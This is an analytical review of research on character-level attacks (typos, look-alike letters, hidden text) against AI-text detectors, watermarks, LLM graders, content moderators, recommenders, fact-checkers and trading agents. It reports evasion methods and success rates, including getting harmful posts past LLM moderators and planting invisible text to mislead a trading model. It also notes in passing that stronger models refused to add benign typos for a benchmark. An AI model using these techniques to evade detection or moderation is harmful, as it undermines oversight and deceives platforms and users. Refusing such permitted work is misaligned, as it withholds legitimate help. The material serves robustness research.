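A high average log-probability per token suggests that a machine wrote the text. A typo lowers the average by splitting a common word into several improbable fragments. Suppose a text has 100 tokens that average −2.0, and the detector flags anything above −2.5 as machine-written. Five typos each replace one token with three fragments that score −8 each. The total falls from −200 to −310, now spread over 110 tokens, so the average drops to about −2.8 and the detector labels the text as human.

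### DetectRL: the 2018 attacks on chatbot output

In *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with DeepWordBug and TextBugger. They collected 2,800 human texts from each of four sources: abstracts of scientific papers, BBC news articles, short stories and Yelp reviews. Four chatbots (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2-70B) wrote texts from the titles, summaries or opening lines of these texts. The researchers then used the TextAttack library to run DeepWordBug, TextBugger and the word-replacement attack TextFooler on the chatbots' texts.

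The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Unedited | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 89.3% | 28.3% | 39.3% | 39.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 79.6% | 62.0% | 66.5% | 31.7% |
| Binoculars | 94.9% | 75.7% | 79.6% | 73.1% |
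| Mean of 11 statistical detectors | 77.7% | 38.0% | 42.1% | 39.7% |
| Mean of 4 trained detectors | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

On a mixture of all three attacks, the statistical detectors averaged 39.2% and the trained ones 97.2%. Log-likelihood's score of 28% means it usually rated a misspelled chatbot text as more human than a text by a person. Reversing its ratings would have worked better, but someone using a detector doesn't know which texts have been attacked.

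Only the DeepWordBug column measures character edits alone. Wu and colleagues wrongly call TextBugger a sentence-level attack. It misspells or replaces single words, as in their own examples of "mathemtical" for "mathematical" and "energy operandi" for "energy operator". They may have chosen the label because the original program ranks sentences before words. An appendix to the paper correctly describes TextBugger as combining character and word edits, though a table there swaps the labels of DeepWordBug and TextFooler.

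Wu and colleagues don't say which model the attacks queried. They tested every detector on the same edited texts, so the attacks were not tailored to each one. An attacker who searched for edits that work against a particular detector could probably lower its accuracy further.

The researchers also ran the attacks on the human texts and left the chatbots' texts unchanged. The statistical detectors' mean score rose from 77.7% to 87.9%, and the log-likelihood detector's score rose from 89.3% to 99.5%. Misspellings evidently make these detectors more likely to classify a text as human, regardless of who added them.

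### What the trained detectors had learned

The trained detectors' near-perfect scores depend on their training data. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on one kind of text at a time and tested it on texts edited by the three attacks. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that really were machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that the detector flagged. (The paper discusses them as AUROC, but they match its F1 figures.)

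| Machine-written texts used in training | F1 on edited texts |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.3% |
| Paraphrased | 78.8% |
| Written with prompts that imitate human style | 86.2% |
| Sentences mixed from several sources | 95.3% |
| Edited by the three attacks | 98.7% |

A classifier trained only on unedited output therefore detected edited output poorly. Training on the attacks' own edits fixed this, but F1 on texts written with human-style prompts was then 87.0%, against 95.7% for the classifier trained on unedited text. The 95.3% for training on mixed sentences is harder to explain, since that training set contained none of the attacks' edits. It suggests that a detector can learn to handle misspellings without training on the exact attack.

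### Detectors in 2026

The successor benchmark, *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses newer chatbots and simpler edits. It tests twelve detectors on texts written in eight languages by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. It alters 15% of the words, chosen at random, by repeating or deleting a letter, substituting a look-alike character or inserting an invisible one. It does not search for the most harmful edits, so the results measure resistance to random noise.

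The table shows F1 averaged over the human and machine classes, first with the threshold that best separated the two classes in training, then with a threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. If the two classes are the same size, a detector that labels every text human scores 33%.

| Detector | Best threshold: unedited → edited | 1% false alarms: unedited → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (statistical) | 75.9% → 45.6% | 59.8% → 36.2% |
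| GECScore (statistical) | 83.2% → 31.0% | 61.7% → 33.4% |
| RepreGuard (statistical) | 73.2% → 66.2% | 57.0% → 50.1% |
| Biscope (trained) | 92.9% → 57.4% | 83.7% → 33.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (trained) | over 99.9% → 97.9% | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| mDeBERTa (trained) | over 99.9% → 98.3% | 99.5% → 97.9% |

With the stricter threshold, GECScore and Biscope did no better on edited texts than a program that never flags anything. Biscope is a trained detector, so training does not guarantee robustness. RepreGuard lost much less than the other statistical methods. The edits barely affected the two strongest classifiers, but paraphrasing cut their best-threshold scores to 77.3% and 73.4%.

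*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a detector that catches far more unedited machine-written text than older methods but is still weakened by typos. It measures how much more probable each token becomes when the scoring model is given all the preceding text instead of only the previous token, then subtracts the gain expected from the model's own probabilities at that point. On the English part of DetectRL-X, with at most 5% of human texts flagged, the detector caught 65.6% of the machine-written texts, compared with 25.3% for the best older method. It caught 31.0% when letters were repeated in the altered words and 21.4% when letters were deleted. Invisible characters raised the figure to 73.5%, so adding them may make a text easier to detect.

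*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes a statistical detector that seems to avoid this problem. It shuffles a text's words and measures how predictable the result is. In the developers' tests, misspellings had little effect, and look-alike characters raised the share of machine-written texts it missed to only 0.6%. The developers think the shuffling outweighs the effect of small irregularities in spelling. They tested the detector on RAID, an older English benchmark, so the results aren't directly comparable with those on DetectRL-X.

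The word "misspelling" also covers edits of very different severity. In *WaveDetect* (2026), another detector study, it means common human errors taken from a fixed dictionary, which are much milder than random deletions in one word out of seven.

A detector's apparent resistance to attack also depends on how readily it labels text as machine-written. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that an attack using look-alike characters succeeded only 30% of the time against a RoBERTa-based detector at its default threshold. At that threshold, the detector also labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. At a threshold strict enough to clear all the human abstracts, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, but the detector recognised only 1.2% of the machine-written texts anyway, so a university or publisher could not use it at either setting.

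### Watermarks and spelling

A watermark is a statistical signal that the developer adds while the model is writing. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model gets a small push towards green ones. A reader can't see the pattern, but a detector with the key can count. If a text has $T$ tokens, of which $S$ are green, and ordinary text would have a green share of $p$, the detector computes

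$$z = \frac{S - pT}{\sqrt{Tp(1-p)}}.$$

With 200 tokens, $p = 0.5$ and 130 green tokens, $z$ is about 4.2. If the tokens were independent, ordinary text would reach that score about once in 90,000 tries. If only 112 tokens were green, $z$ would be 1.7, which ordinary text would reach about once in 22 tries.

The detector receives text, not the model's tokens, so it has to split the text into tokens again. A changed letter can alter that split. The colours of the new tokens are unrelated to how the model was pushed, so part of the signal disappears. In designs where each token's colour depends on the token before it, the misspelling also weakens the signal in the next word.

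Li (2026), in *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking*, moved the signal from tokens to bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte. The model still writes in tokens but is biased towards those made up mostly of green bytes. Without splitting the text into tokens, the detector strips out spaces and invisible characters, colours each remaining byte according to the byte before it, and counts the green ones.

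This limits how far the damage from a typo can spread. If an edit replaces $r$ bytes with $s$ bytes, and each colour depends on the previous $L$ bytes, the edit can change the green count by at most

$$\max(r, s) + L.$$

Writing "favorlte" for "favorite" replaces one byte. With $L = 1$, this change can affect only the "l" and the "t" after it. Added spaces and invisible characters have no effect because the detector removes them first.

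Li compared the method with two token-based watermarks, KGW and Unigram, on 128 writing prompts, using Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In KGW, colours depend on the preceding token, and in Unigram they are fixed. The attack was a search with full access to the detector's score, and it could alter 5% of the words with several kinds of character edit. The table gives the AUC (the same measure as AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1) for telling watermarked texts from unwatermarked ones.

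| Watermark | Qwen: clean → attacked | Gemma: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.86 → 0.24 | 0.89 → 0.34 |
| Unigram, with text cleaned before detection | 0.80 → 0.41 | 0.86 → 0.49 |
| Byte-based | 0.75 → 0.53 | 0.85 → 0.66 |

The byte-based watermark kept the most signal, but its AUC on Qwen was 0.53, hardly better than chance. It also started from a weaker signal, so the watermarks were not equally detectable before the attack. When the attack could alter 30% of the words, every method failed. In a test with one key, raising the length limit from 200 to 400 tokens increased the AUC under attack from 0.54 to 0.60 on Qwen and from 0.68 to 0.74 on Gemma.

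The benefit seems to come from using small units, which a typo damages only locally, and may not depend much on bytes themselves. Li also tried tokens, whole words, characters and bytes under the same rules. On Qwen, the AUC under attack was 0.21 for both tokens and words, 0.49 for characters and 0.47 for bytes.

The method is far from ready for use. Visible symbols that the detector does not strip out can defeat the default version. Ignoring everything except letters prevents this, but is unsuitable for code or for texts in which numbers matter. The watermark also reduces text quality somewhat. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, rose by 5% on Qwen but averaged 2.3 times the normal level on Gemma, where a few odd outputs can dominate the mean. Li found no advantage against paraphrasing.

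False accusations are the most serious problem. In an earlier check, Li set a threshold that should have flagged one human text in 1,000, but it flagged 88 in 1,000 from a source not used to set it. Two earlier variants of the detector, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms, detected none of 128 watermarked texts. Even if a method ranks attacked texts better than its rivals, it may not be possible to use it to identify any one of them as watermarked with confidence.

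Li's experiments don't show how commercial watermarks would fare. Li did not test Google's SynthID-Text, which Gemini uses and which is also based on tokens. Li also did not have people judge whether the attacked texts still read well.

### Models that mark misspelled answers

Many researchers and companies now use a language model to grade other models' answers. If someone added misspellings to an answer before it was graded, the model that wrote it could lose marks for errors it had not made. The best available evidence is indirect because it comes from answers written by students.

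Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, gave Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, school science questions, each with a reference answer, a marking guide and a student's answer. On unaltered answers, the model agreed with human markers 76% of the time when choosing between correct and incorrect, and 57% when choosing among five categories. The researchers then randomly altered the students' answers. Replacing words with synonyms lowered agreement the most, typos and simulated scanning errors also lowered it measurably, and added hyphens made almost no difference.

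Deng and colleagues present the typo results only in a chart, and they measure agreement with human markers rather than changes in the marks. Agreement would fall if a grader wrongly raised some marks and lowered others, even if the average mark stayed the same. They also took the human marks for the original answers as correct for the altered ones. That is reasonable for a misspelling such as "condcts heat" but not for a synonym that changes the science, and the researchers suspect that some replacements altered the meaning.

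*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) looked at the marks directly and found a much smaller effect. It tested an automated scoring system based on a language model by inserting, deleting and substituting characters at random. The mean score hardly changed until about 30% of the characters contained an error, and even at 35% the effect was small. At a 30% error rate, only about one five-letter word in six is left intact. A person would struggle to read such a text, so the steady score may not be entirely a good sign. The system may have reconstructed the words, or it may have relied on something that misspellings don't affect, such as the length of the response. A steady mean could also hide changes in individual marks.

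A grader can also understand a misspelled word and still rate the answer lower. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared how people and language models perceive unconventional spellings. It also tested whether the models could give the standard spelling of each word. Most models got every one right, and only one scored below 90%. So when a model rates an unconventional spelling differently, it has not necessarily failed to recognise the word.

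Studies of deliberate attacks on graders have mostly tested methods other than misspelling. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran fifteen attacks on models that judge other models' answers. These include planted instructions, fake reasoning and specially optimised phrases, but none uses misspellings, so their success rates don't show how misspellings affect a grader.

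### When a misspelling should cost marks

Whether a lower mark for a misspelled answer is a mistake depends on the rubric, the list of criteria the grader has to apply. Suppose a student writes that a metal spoon feels cold because it "condcts heat" away from the hand. If the rubric awards a point for naming conduction, a grader that withholds that point has made an error. If the rubric also awards a point for spelling, the answer should lose only the spelling point.

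Some misspellings change the content. "Adsorption" differs from "absorption" by one letter but is a different process, in which a substance collects on a surface instead of soaking into the material. Someone marking a chemistry answer has good reason to take the word as written. Markers also have good reason to take a wrong digit in a calculation as written, or a misspelled variable name that stops a program from running.

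To separate errors from proper deductions, researchers would need human marks for the altered answer as well as the original. Let $m$ be the model's mark and $h$ the mark that a careful person gives under the same rubric. For an answer $x$ and its misspelled version $x'$, the part of the change that the rubric does not justify is

$$[m(x') - m(x)] - [h(x') - h(x)].$$

If the model takes off two points and the human marker takes off one, the unjustified change is −1. If both take off one, it is zero. Using only the original human marks means assuming that $h(x') = h(x)$, so every deduction the model makes for spelling would count as an error.

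Instructions such as "rate the overall quality of this response" are harder to apply because they don't specify how much spelling should count. Reasonable people could disagree about whether three typos in a correct and helpful answer should lower its score by half a point or not at all. A rubric for comparing models can avoid this dispute by scoring correctness and presentation separately. If a harmless typo then lowers the correctness score, the grader has clearly made an error.

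## Simulated attackers against moderation, recommendation and trading systems

Someone who misspells a post to get it past a content filter has a limited number of tries and usually learns only whether the post appeared. To simulate this, researchers must decide what counts as success, how many queries the attacker may send, and what the system reveals after each one. These choices strongly affect which attack looks best.

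### Searching without a score

DeepWordBug and TextBugger choose which words to alter by measuring how much the model's confidence changes when they remove or replace each one. If a moderation system returns only "accept" or "reject", these attacks can detect a difference only when the decision changes. Removing any single word from a 200-word post may not change the decision, in which case 200 queries leave all the words tied. Comparing several misspellings of one word fails for the same reason.

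Attackers usually get around this by preparing the misspellings on a surrogate model, but the attack can become much less effective when transferred to the target. This happened when Li and colleagues attacked commercial sentiment services, even though their surrogates did the same job as the targets, classifying reviews by their wording. Attacks are likely to transfer even less well when the surrogate works differently from the target.

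### Fifty queries against a misinformation filter

Even when an attacker can see the model's scores, a query limit can stop the search before it makes any edits. The simulated platform of Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text and took its texts from BODEGA, the test environment introduced in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*.

Their rewriting program, TREPAT, has a language model rephrase each fragment of a text. It splits each rephrasing into separate changes, such as "surge in" for "rise of", and tries them in combination. At each step it continues from the five versions that have lowered the classifier's confidence most. A simpler variant sends the classifier whole rephrasings. For comparison, the researchers ran BERT-ATTACK, which replaces single words. Like DeepWordBug, BERT-ATTACK first tests every word to see which affects the classifier most.

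The table shows how often each attack changed the decision of a classifier based on BERT.

| Task | Mean length | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK, words in random order | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 34.6% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| False claims | 41 words | 30.9% | 16.8% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5.3% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
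| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 0.0% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-ATTACK never fooled the classifier on news articles when limited to 50 queries per article, because ranking the words of an average article would take about 700. Its success rate rose to 11% when it skipped the ranking and took words in random order. On false claims, where the ranking usually fitted within the limit, ranking the words nearly doubled the success rate compared with random order.

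Przybyła and colleagues did not test misspellings, but DeepWordBug's ranking would run into the same limit of 50 queries. The original TextBugger would need fewer queries because it ranks sentences before words, but it could still exceed the limit. For an article with 35 sentences of 20 words each, it would use 35 queries to rank the sentences and 20 to rank the words of the first one it attacked, for a total of 55. On a 24-word sentence, either program could rank the words with about half the queries left.

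Whole rephrasings changed the most decisions but also altered the texts most. On propaganda, their computed similarity in meaning to the originals averaged 0.54, compared with 0.71 for TREPAT's small changes. Two linguists also compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack and, when they had a clear preference, chose TREPAT's as closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. BERT-ATTACK, for example, replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward". A misspelling such as "Gaurdian" would have left the name recognisable, so we can't tell from this comparison whether rewriting preserves meaning better than misspelling does.

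TREPAT performed best at limits of 10 to 100 queries, but at 250 an attack designed for unlimited queries did better. Przybyła and colleagues deliberately let the attacker see the classifier's score in every case, so that their program would be useful to a service testing its own filter but not to someone attacking that filter from outside.

### Ten queries against fact-checkers

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker that saw only the verdict, "true" or "false", with no score, and had ten queries per claim. The attacker consisted of two GPT-4o agents. One rewrote the claim, and the other used the failed attempts to revise the first agent's instructions. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same table of results with further analysis, so the two papers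 count as one experiment.

The targets were four fact-checking systems, which look for evidence about a claim and then judge whether it supports the claim. The research systems Verifact and ICL and the commercial system Perplexity use large language models. ClaimBuster is older and finds evidence by matching words. The researchers took 500 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and altered them by running DeepWordBug and TextBugger against a surrogate, a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar statements. They then tested the altered statements on the four systems.

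| Attack | ICL | Verifact | Perplexity | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, via surrogate | 1.97% | 1.46% | 0.23% | 10.82% |
| TextBugger, via surrogate | 2.80% | 1.94% | 0.00% | 22.95% |
| Rewriting, fixed instructions | 20.11% | 35.92% | 14.55% | 95.02% |
| Rewriting, revised instructions | 30.35% | 40.34% | 19.95% | 97.02% |

These rates appear to count only claims that the system first judged correctly. Perplexity judged 431 of the 500 claims correctly, so DeepWordBug's 0.23% is a single claim. The average rate for rewriting in *CAMOUFLAGE* is 46.9% across all four systems, but 30.2% without ClaimBuster.

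The misspelling attacks were at a disadvantage. The surrogate did not look anything up, so a typo that pushed it towards "true" would not necessarily mislead a system that searches the web. Every altered claim also had to pass a check by GPT-4o-mini for grammar and readability, which a misspelled claim could fail even if it fooled the fact-checker.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that only the rewriting attack could query the targets while it searched. They argue that rewriting itself explains most of the gap, because the attack did well even with fixed instructions. But the fixed-instruction version could try up to ten rewrites on the real target, so its results include the benefit of direct access.

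A fairer test would send ten random misspellings of each claim straight to the target. If each misspelling had an independent 3% chance of reversing the verdict, at least one would succeed about 26% of the time ($1 - 0.97^{10}$). Some claims are much easier to attack than others, so attempts on the same claim are not independent and the real figure would be lower. It could still be well above the 2% in the table.

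Some of the successful rewrites are also open to question. The original claims averaged 103 characters, and the successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer, with average edit distances of 70 to 86. They often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues regard these as changes of style, but a claim that a senator "reportedly" took a bribe is weaker than a claim that the senator took one, and a fact-checker could reasonably judge it differently. The researchers used human ratings of 200 pairs to set the thresholds for their automatic similarity checks, and they say people still need to evaluate the attack's actual outputs.

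### Twelve rounds against current models

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the newest moderators in any of these simulations. They collected 5,002 Chinese posts that platforms' filters had missed and users had later reported. The posts' writers had used tricks such as replacing a character with one that sounds the same, splitting a character into its parts, inserting symbols and using coded expressions.

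Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and tricks. A language model rewrote the posts in each group according to a shared strategy. After each round, the model proposed a new strategy based on which posts the moderator had blocked, and this replaced the old one only if it scored better. A post counted as a success if it passed the moderator and the same language model, acting as a judge, still recognised the harmful intent.

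After twelve rounds, the attack succeeded on an average of 80.3% of posts against seven leading models acting as moderators, ranging from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. Rates also varied by subject. GPT-5.5 missed 46.8% of the abusive posts but 97.7% of those about gambling and fraud.

The attack needed no confidence scores, so character changes can evidently be part of a successful attack on a system that only accepts or rejects posts. It is unclear how much they contributed, because Jian and colleagues count them together with wording changes. The original posts were also unusually hard to filter, since each had already passed one filter.

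### Getting a product into the top 50

Unlike a spammer, a seller wants an online shop to recommend a product. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, studied recommenders that represent each product by a vector computed from its text. These recommenders compare the product vectors with one representing the user's tastes and list the closest products.

Wang and colleagues built TextSimu, an attack to promote unpopular products. It extracts keywords from the descriptions of 50 similar but popular products. Five agents with different personas then rewrite the target product's description to resemble those descriptions, and TextSimu merges their versions. It puts the merged description into the recommender, checks whether the product appears in more users' lists, and lets the agents discuss further changes.

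The table shows how often the promoted products appeared in users' top 50, for a collection of 9,247 beauty products.

| Recommender | TextBugger | Text copied from a random product | TextSimu |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRec | 0.06% | 0.22% | 2.81% |
| ZESRec | 0.07% | 0.34% | 3.15% |
| UnisRec | 0.10% | 0.46% | 5.11% |
| Recformer | 0.14% | 0.64% | 7.42% |

On musical instruments and office products, TextBugger again never exceeded 0.14%. Even copying the description of a random product worked better.

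Wang and colleagues think that TextBugger's edits are too small to affect the vectors much. The difference between fooling a classifier and promoting a product in a ranking probably matters at least as much. In a two-label classifier the scores add up to 1, so weakening the evidence for "negative", which misspelling does well, raises the score for "positive". In a ranking, misspelling "moisturiser" makes a description less like that of a moisturiser, but it doesn't make the product resemble anything that users want. To reach a list of 50, the product has to overtake all but 49 of the 9,246 others, for many users with different tastes.

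A search for misspellings can do much better if it pursues the seller's goal from the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, changed DeepWordBug's goal from flipping a label to raising a product's predicted appeal. For a product title $t$, they looked for an altered title $t'$ that achieves

$$\max_{t'} \; \mathbb{E}_u\big[f(u, t')\big],$$

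where $f(u, t')$ is the recommender's score for user $u$ and the average runs over a group of users. The table shows how often the promoted products appeared in users' top 50 on Recformer, one of the models that Wang and colleagues also attacked.

| Products | Original title | ChatGPT rewrite | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.28% | 0.29% | 1.49% | 1.55% |
| Beauty | 0.46% | 0.58% | 2.13% | 2.84% |
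| Toys | 0.44% | 0.55% | 1.60% | 2.23% |

DeepWordBug raised exposure by 264% to 427% and needed only 33 to 47 queries per title. TextFooler, which replaces words, did somewhat better but needed about twice as many queries. ChatGPT's rewrites did far worse than either, but it was asked only for an attractive title and got no feedback from the recommender.

The two studies therefore seem to disagree about rewriting mainly because they gave different attacks the advantage. In TextSimu, the rewriting agents had feedback and a suitable goal, while TextBugger had a goal meant for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues gave the feedback to the misspelling attack. They also altered titles after training the recommender and chose products at random, whereas Wang and colleagues altered descriptions before training and chose unpopular products.

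DeepWordBug changed an average of 4.3 words per title on sports products, and the word-overlap score between old and new titles fell to 0.45, where 1 means identical. A shopper would probably notice a title with that many errors, although Zhang and colleagues describe such changes as subtle. An ordinary seller also couldn't see the recommender's scores.

### One altered headline in fourteen months

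*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) simulated an attacker who sends no queries and can alter headlines about one company on one day. The target was an automated trading program with a million dollars and ten large US stocks. The simulation used real prices and headlines from February 2024 to April 2025.

The program matched each headline to a company and scored its sentiment from −1 to 1 with FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text. For each stock it then computed

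$$\Sigma = w_p\,\Delta + w_n\,\bar{s},$$

where $\Delta$ is the price change forecast by a separate model, $\bar{s}$ is the average sentiment over seven days, and the weights $w_p$ and $w_n$ add up to 1. It bought when $\Sigma$ rose above a threshold and bet against the stock when $\Sigma$ fell below the negative of that threshold. Without an attack it earned 19.22% over the 14 months, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

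Rizvani and colleagues tested two manipulations separately, repeating the simulation for each combination of company and day.

| | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the headline | Cyrillic letters in the company's name | an invisible phrase, "losses and layoffs" |
| Step disrupted | matching the headline to a company | scoring its sentiment |
| Effect on headlines | 99.1% not matched correctly | 65.6% switched between positive and negative |
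| Mean change in return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Largest loss | 17.70 points | 17.7 points |

Only the look-alike letters are a character-level attack. The hidden text adds words that the model reads and people can't see. The 3.67 points are the mean loss from look-alike letters alone, measured over 14 months. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, instead attributes them to both manipulations combined and describes them as a fall in annual returns.

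The look-alike letters hardly changed the model's sentiment scores for the headlines, but they prevented the trading program from matching headlines to companies, so it missed the news. In one set of nine headlines about Nvidia, the number matched to the company fell from eight to none, while no sentiment score moved by more than about 0.22.

A few missing headlines can reduce the return so much because each changed trade alters how much money is available for later trades. The largest loss, from altered Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, wiped out most of the 14-month profit, but altering Nvidia headlines the next day raised the return by 4.58 points. A strategy this sensitive might also react strongly to harmless disturbances, such as a delayed trade. Comparing the attack with such disturbances would show how much of the average loss comes from the missing news itself.

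The choice of language model made a large difference. Correct matches fell from 90.0% of headlines to 0.9% with FinBERT, from 94.5% to 50.0% with GPT-5, and only from 96.7% to 88.4% with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Rizvani and colleagues report that o3 recognised the Cyrillic letters and corrected for them. Returns rose or fell by an average of 4.46 points with FinBERT, 2.0 with GPT-5 and 0.5 with o3.

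An attacker would need control over a headline, as a dishonest publisher would have, and the altered characters would have to reach the model. The second condition seems easy to meet. Rizvani and colleagues found that none of four popular programs for collecting web text converts look-alike letters by default, and only one removes hidden text. They also asked 27 finance professionals whether manipulated news of any kind, including plain lies, could mislead an AI system into a bad trade, and 24 thought this was at least somewhat realistic.

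Fabricated news can also work well against trading agents. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports that it succeeded 62% of the time on average over 10,000 simulated trading decisions. In AutoRedTrader, another simulation, Ren and colleagues report that 69% of fake items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. These rates count decisions, so they can't be compared with losses in percentage points. An invented story could also deceive a human trader, whereas people can still read the correct news in a headline with look-alike letters.

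### When changing letters is enough

Character edits are most competitive when a system depends on recognising an exact name. In the trading simulation, the same substitution worked on almost every headline, so the attacker needed no feedback. Character edits also do well when the attacker can see a score that reflects the real goal and the text is short enough to search for effective edits, as with product titles.

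Rewriting works better than misspelling when the text is long or the attacker has to add something, such as a resemblance to popular products. It also suits systems that reveal only a verdict, because rewriting a whole sentence changes the text more than a typo does, so the attacker gets more out of each query. The size of this last advantage is uncertain because none of these experiments tested misspelling and rewriting with the same goal and the same access to the target. Real evaders can use both, and the posts that Jian and colleagues collected include both altered characters and coded wording.

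## Misspelled and corrupted messages in simulations with several agents

The simulations of content filters, recommenders and trading programs each had one attacker and one system. A group of agents exchanges many messages before it reaches a result, and a misspelling can enter any of them. For example, a customer might ask a travel company's assistant to cancel a booking. The assistant looks up the booking with a software tool and tells another agent to pay the refund, and a separate model checks the finished case. The table shows where an edit could enter this process and what researchers altered in the experiments below.

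| Entry point | Example | Altered in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | the customer types "cancle my bokoing" | letters or meaning |
| Tool to agent | the booking system returns "delyaed" | tool names, error messages or meaning |
| Agent to agent | the refund agent receives "refnud in full" | not tested |
| Agent to final judge | the closing report contains "recieved" | letters, but only in students' answers |

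Researchers often call all of these changes "noise", although misspelled messages and false ones test different abilities.

### Misspelled requests to one agent

*AgentRobustBench* has the most direct test of ordinary typos in requests to an agent. Its 199 short tasks, taken from five older benchmarks, require a model to choose the right software tool and fill in its settings. In one task the user writes "Find teh type of gene mutaiton" and gives an identification number. The model has to call a tool that looks up mutations rather than one that lists collectable items in a video game. The agent works alone and has a single turn.

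GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the typos. It had instructions to add two to four per request and to leave numbers, dates, names and technical terms alone. The developers chose it because stronger models tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to add any. GPT-4o-mini did not query the models under test, so the typos did not come from a search for edits that would make those models fail.

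The table gives accuracy for six of the 21 models, with three kinds of rewording for comparison. LoopTool-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in tool use.

| Model | Clean | Typos in request | Reworded request | Reworded tool descriptions | Reworded setting descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 58.8% | 66.8% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
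| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.9% | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 76.9% |
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 61.8% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 67.8% |

All 21 models did worse with typos, losing between 3.0 and 13.1 points, with a mean of 7.7. Rewording the whole request lowered scores by only 2.1 points on average. The paper's headline finding is that changes to what the agent reads lower accuracy by less than 5%, but this figure averages typos with three kinds of rewording, which hides most of the effect of typos.

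The published margin of error for each model's loss is about nine points, so most of the individual losses could be due to chance. But the margins seem to treat the clean and misspelled runs as if they had used different tasks, and comparing each task with its own misspelled version would normally narrow them. Every model also lost accuracy, which is unlikely to happen by chance, even though they all faced the same typos.

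The larger Qwen models lost a greater share of their original scores than the smaller ones. Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8% and Qwen3-32B about 13%. The results cover only 199 tasks, so they are weak evidence that size makes an agent more vulnerable, but they don't suggest that size protects it.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from copied errors. The scoring program compares the settings in the agent's call with the expected ones, so an agent that books an appointment for "Jonh" because the user typed "Jonh" can be marked wrong. GPT-4o-mini was told not to alter names, but another language model checked 50 of its requests and found an altered name in one. If that rate held for all the tasks, about four would be affected, while the 7.7-point loss amounts to about fifteen tasks. Copied names therefore probably don't explain most of the loss, but a sample of 50 is too small to be sure.

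The test is also harsher than real use because it allows only one turn. An agent that replied "Did you mean John?" would score zero because it made no tool call, but in a longer conversation that question might prevent a mistake.

Copying a typo can do more damage when the message goes to an ordinary program instead of a language model. The developers included typos partly because of a fault reported in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building agents. A user's typo ended up in the name of the tool that the agent tried to call, and the software crashed because no such tool existed. A language model might have recognised the intended name, but the program required an exact match.

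### Training on altered tasks

The developers also tried to train a model to cope with such changes. They started from Qwen2.5-3B and used an existing method in which the model attempts each task several times, here four, and training makes the better attempts more likely. An attempt earns reward for a well-formed call, the right tool and the right settings. The original method used about 4,000 clean examples. The developers replaced these with altered examples spread evenly over sixteen kinds of change, so only about 250 contained typos.

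The model trained on clean examples lost 7.5 points when requests contained typos, and the one trained on altered examples lost 4.0. They scored 56.3% and 60.3% on the misspelled requests, a difference of eight tasks out of 199. A third model, trained on half clean and half altered examples, lost 8.5 points. The gain on typos is therefore too small and inconsistent to credit to the training. The training had a clearer effect when tool descriptions were misleading, reducing the loss from 45 points to 33.

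### Altered tools and failed calls

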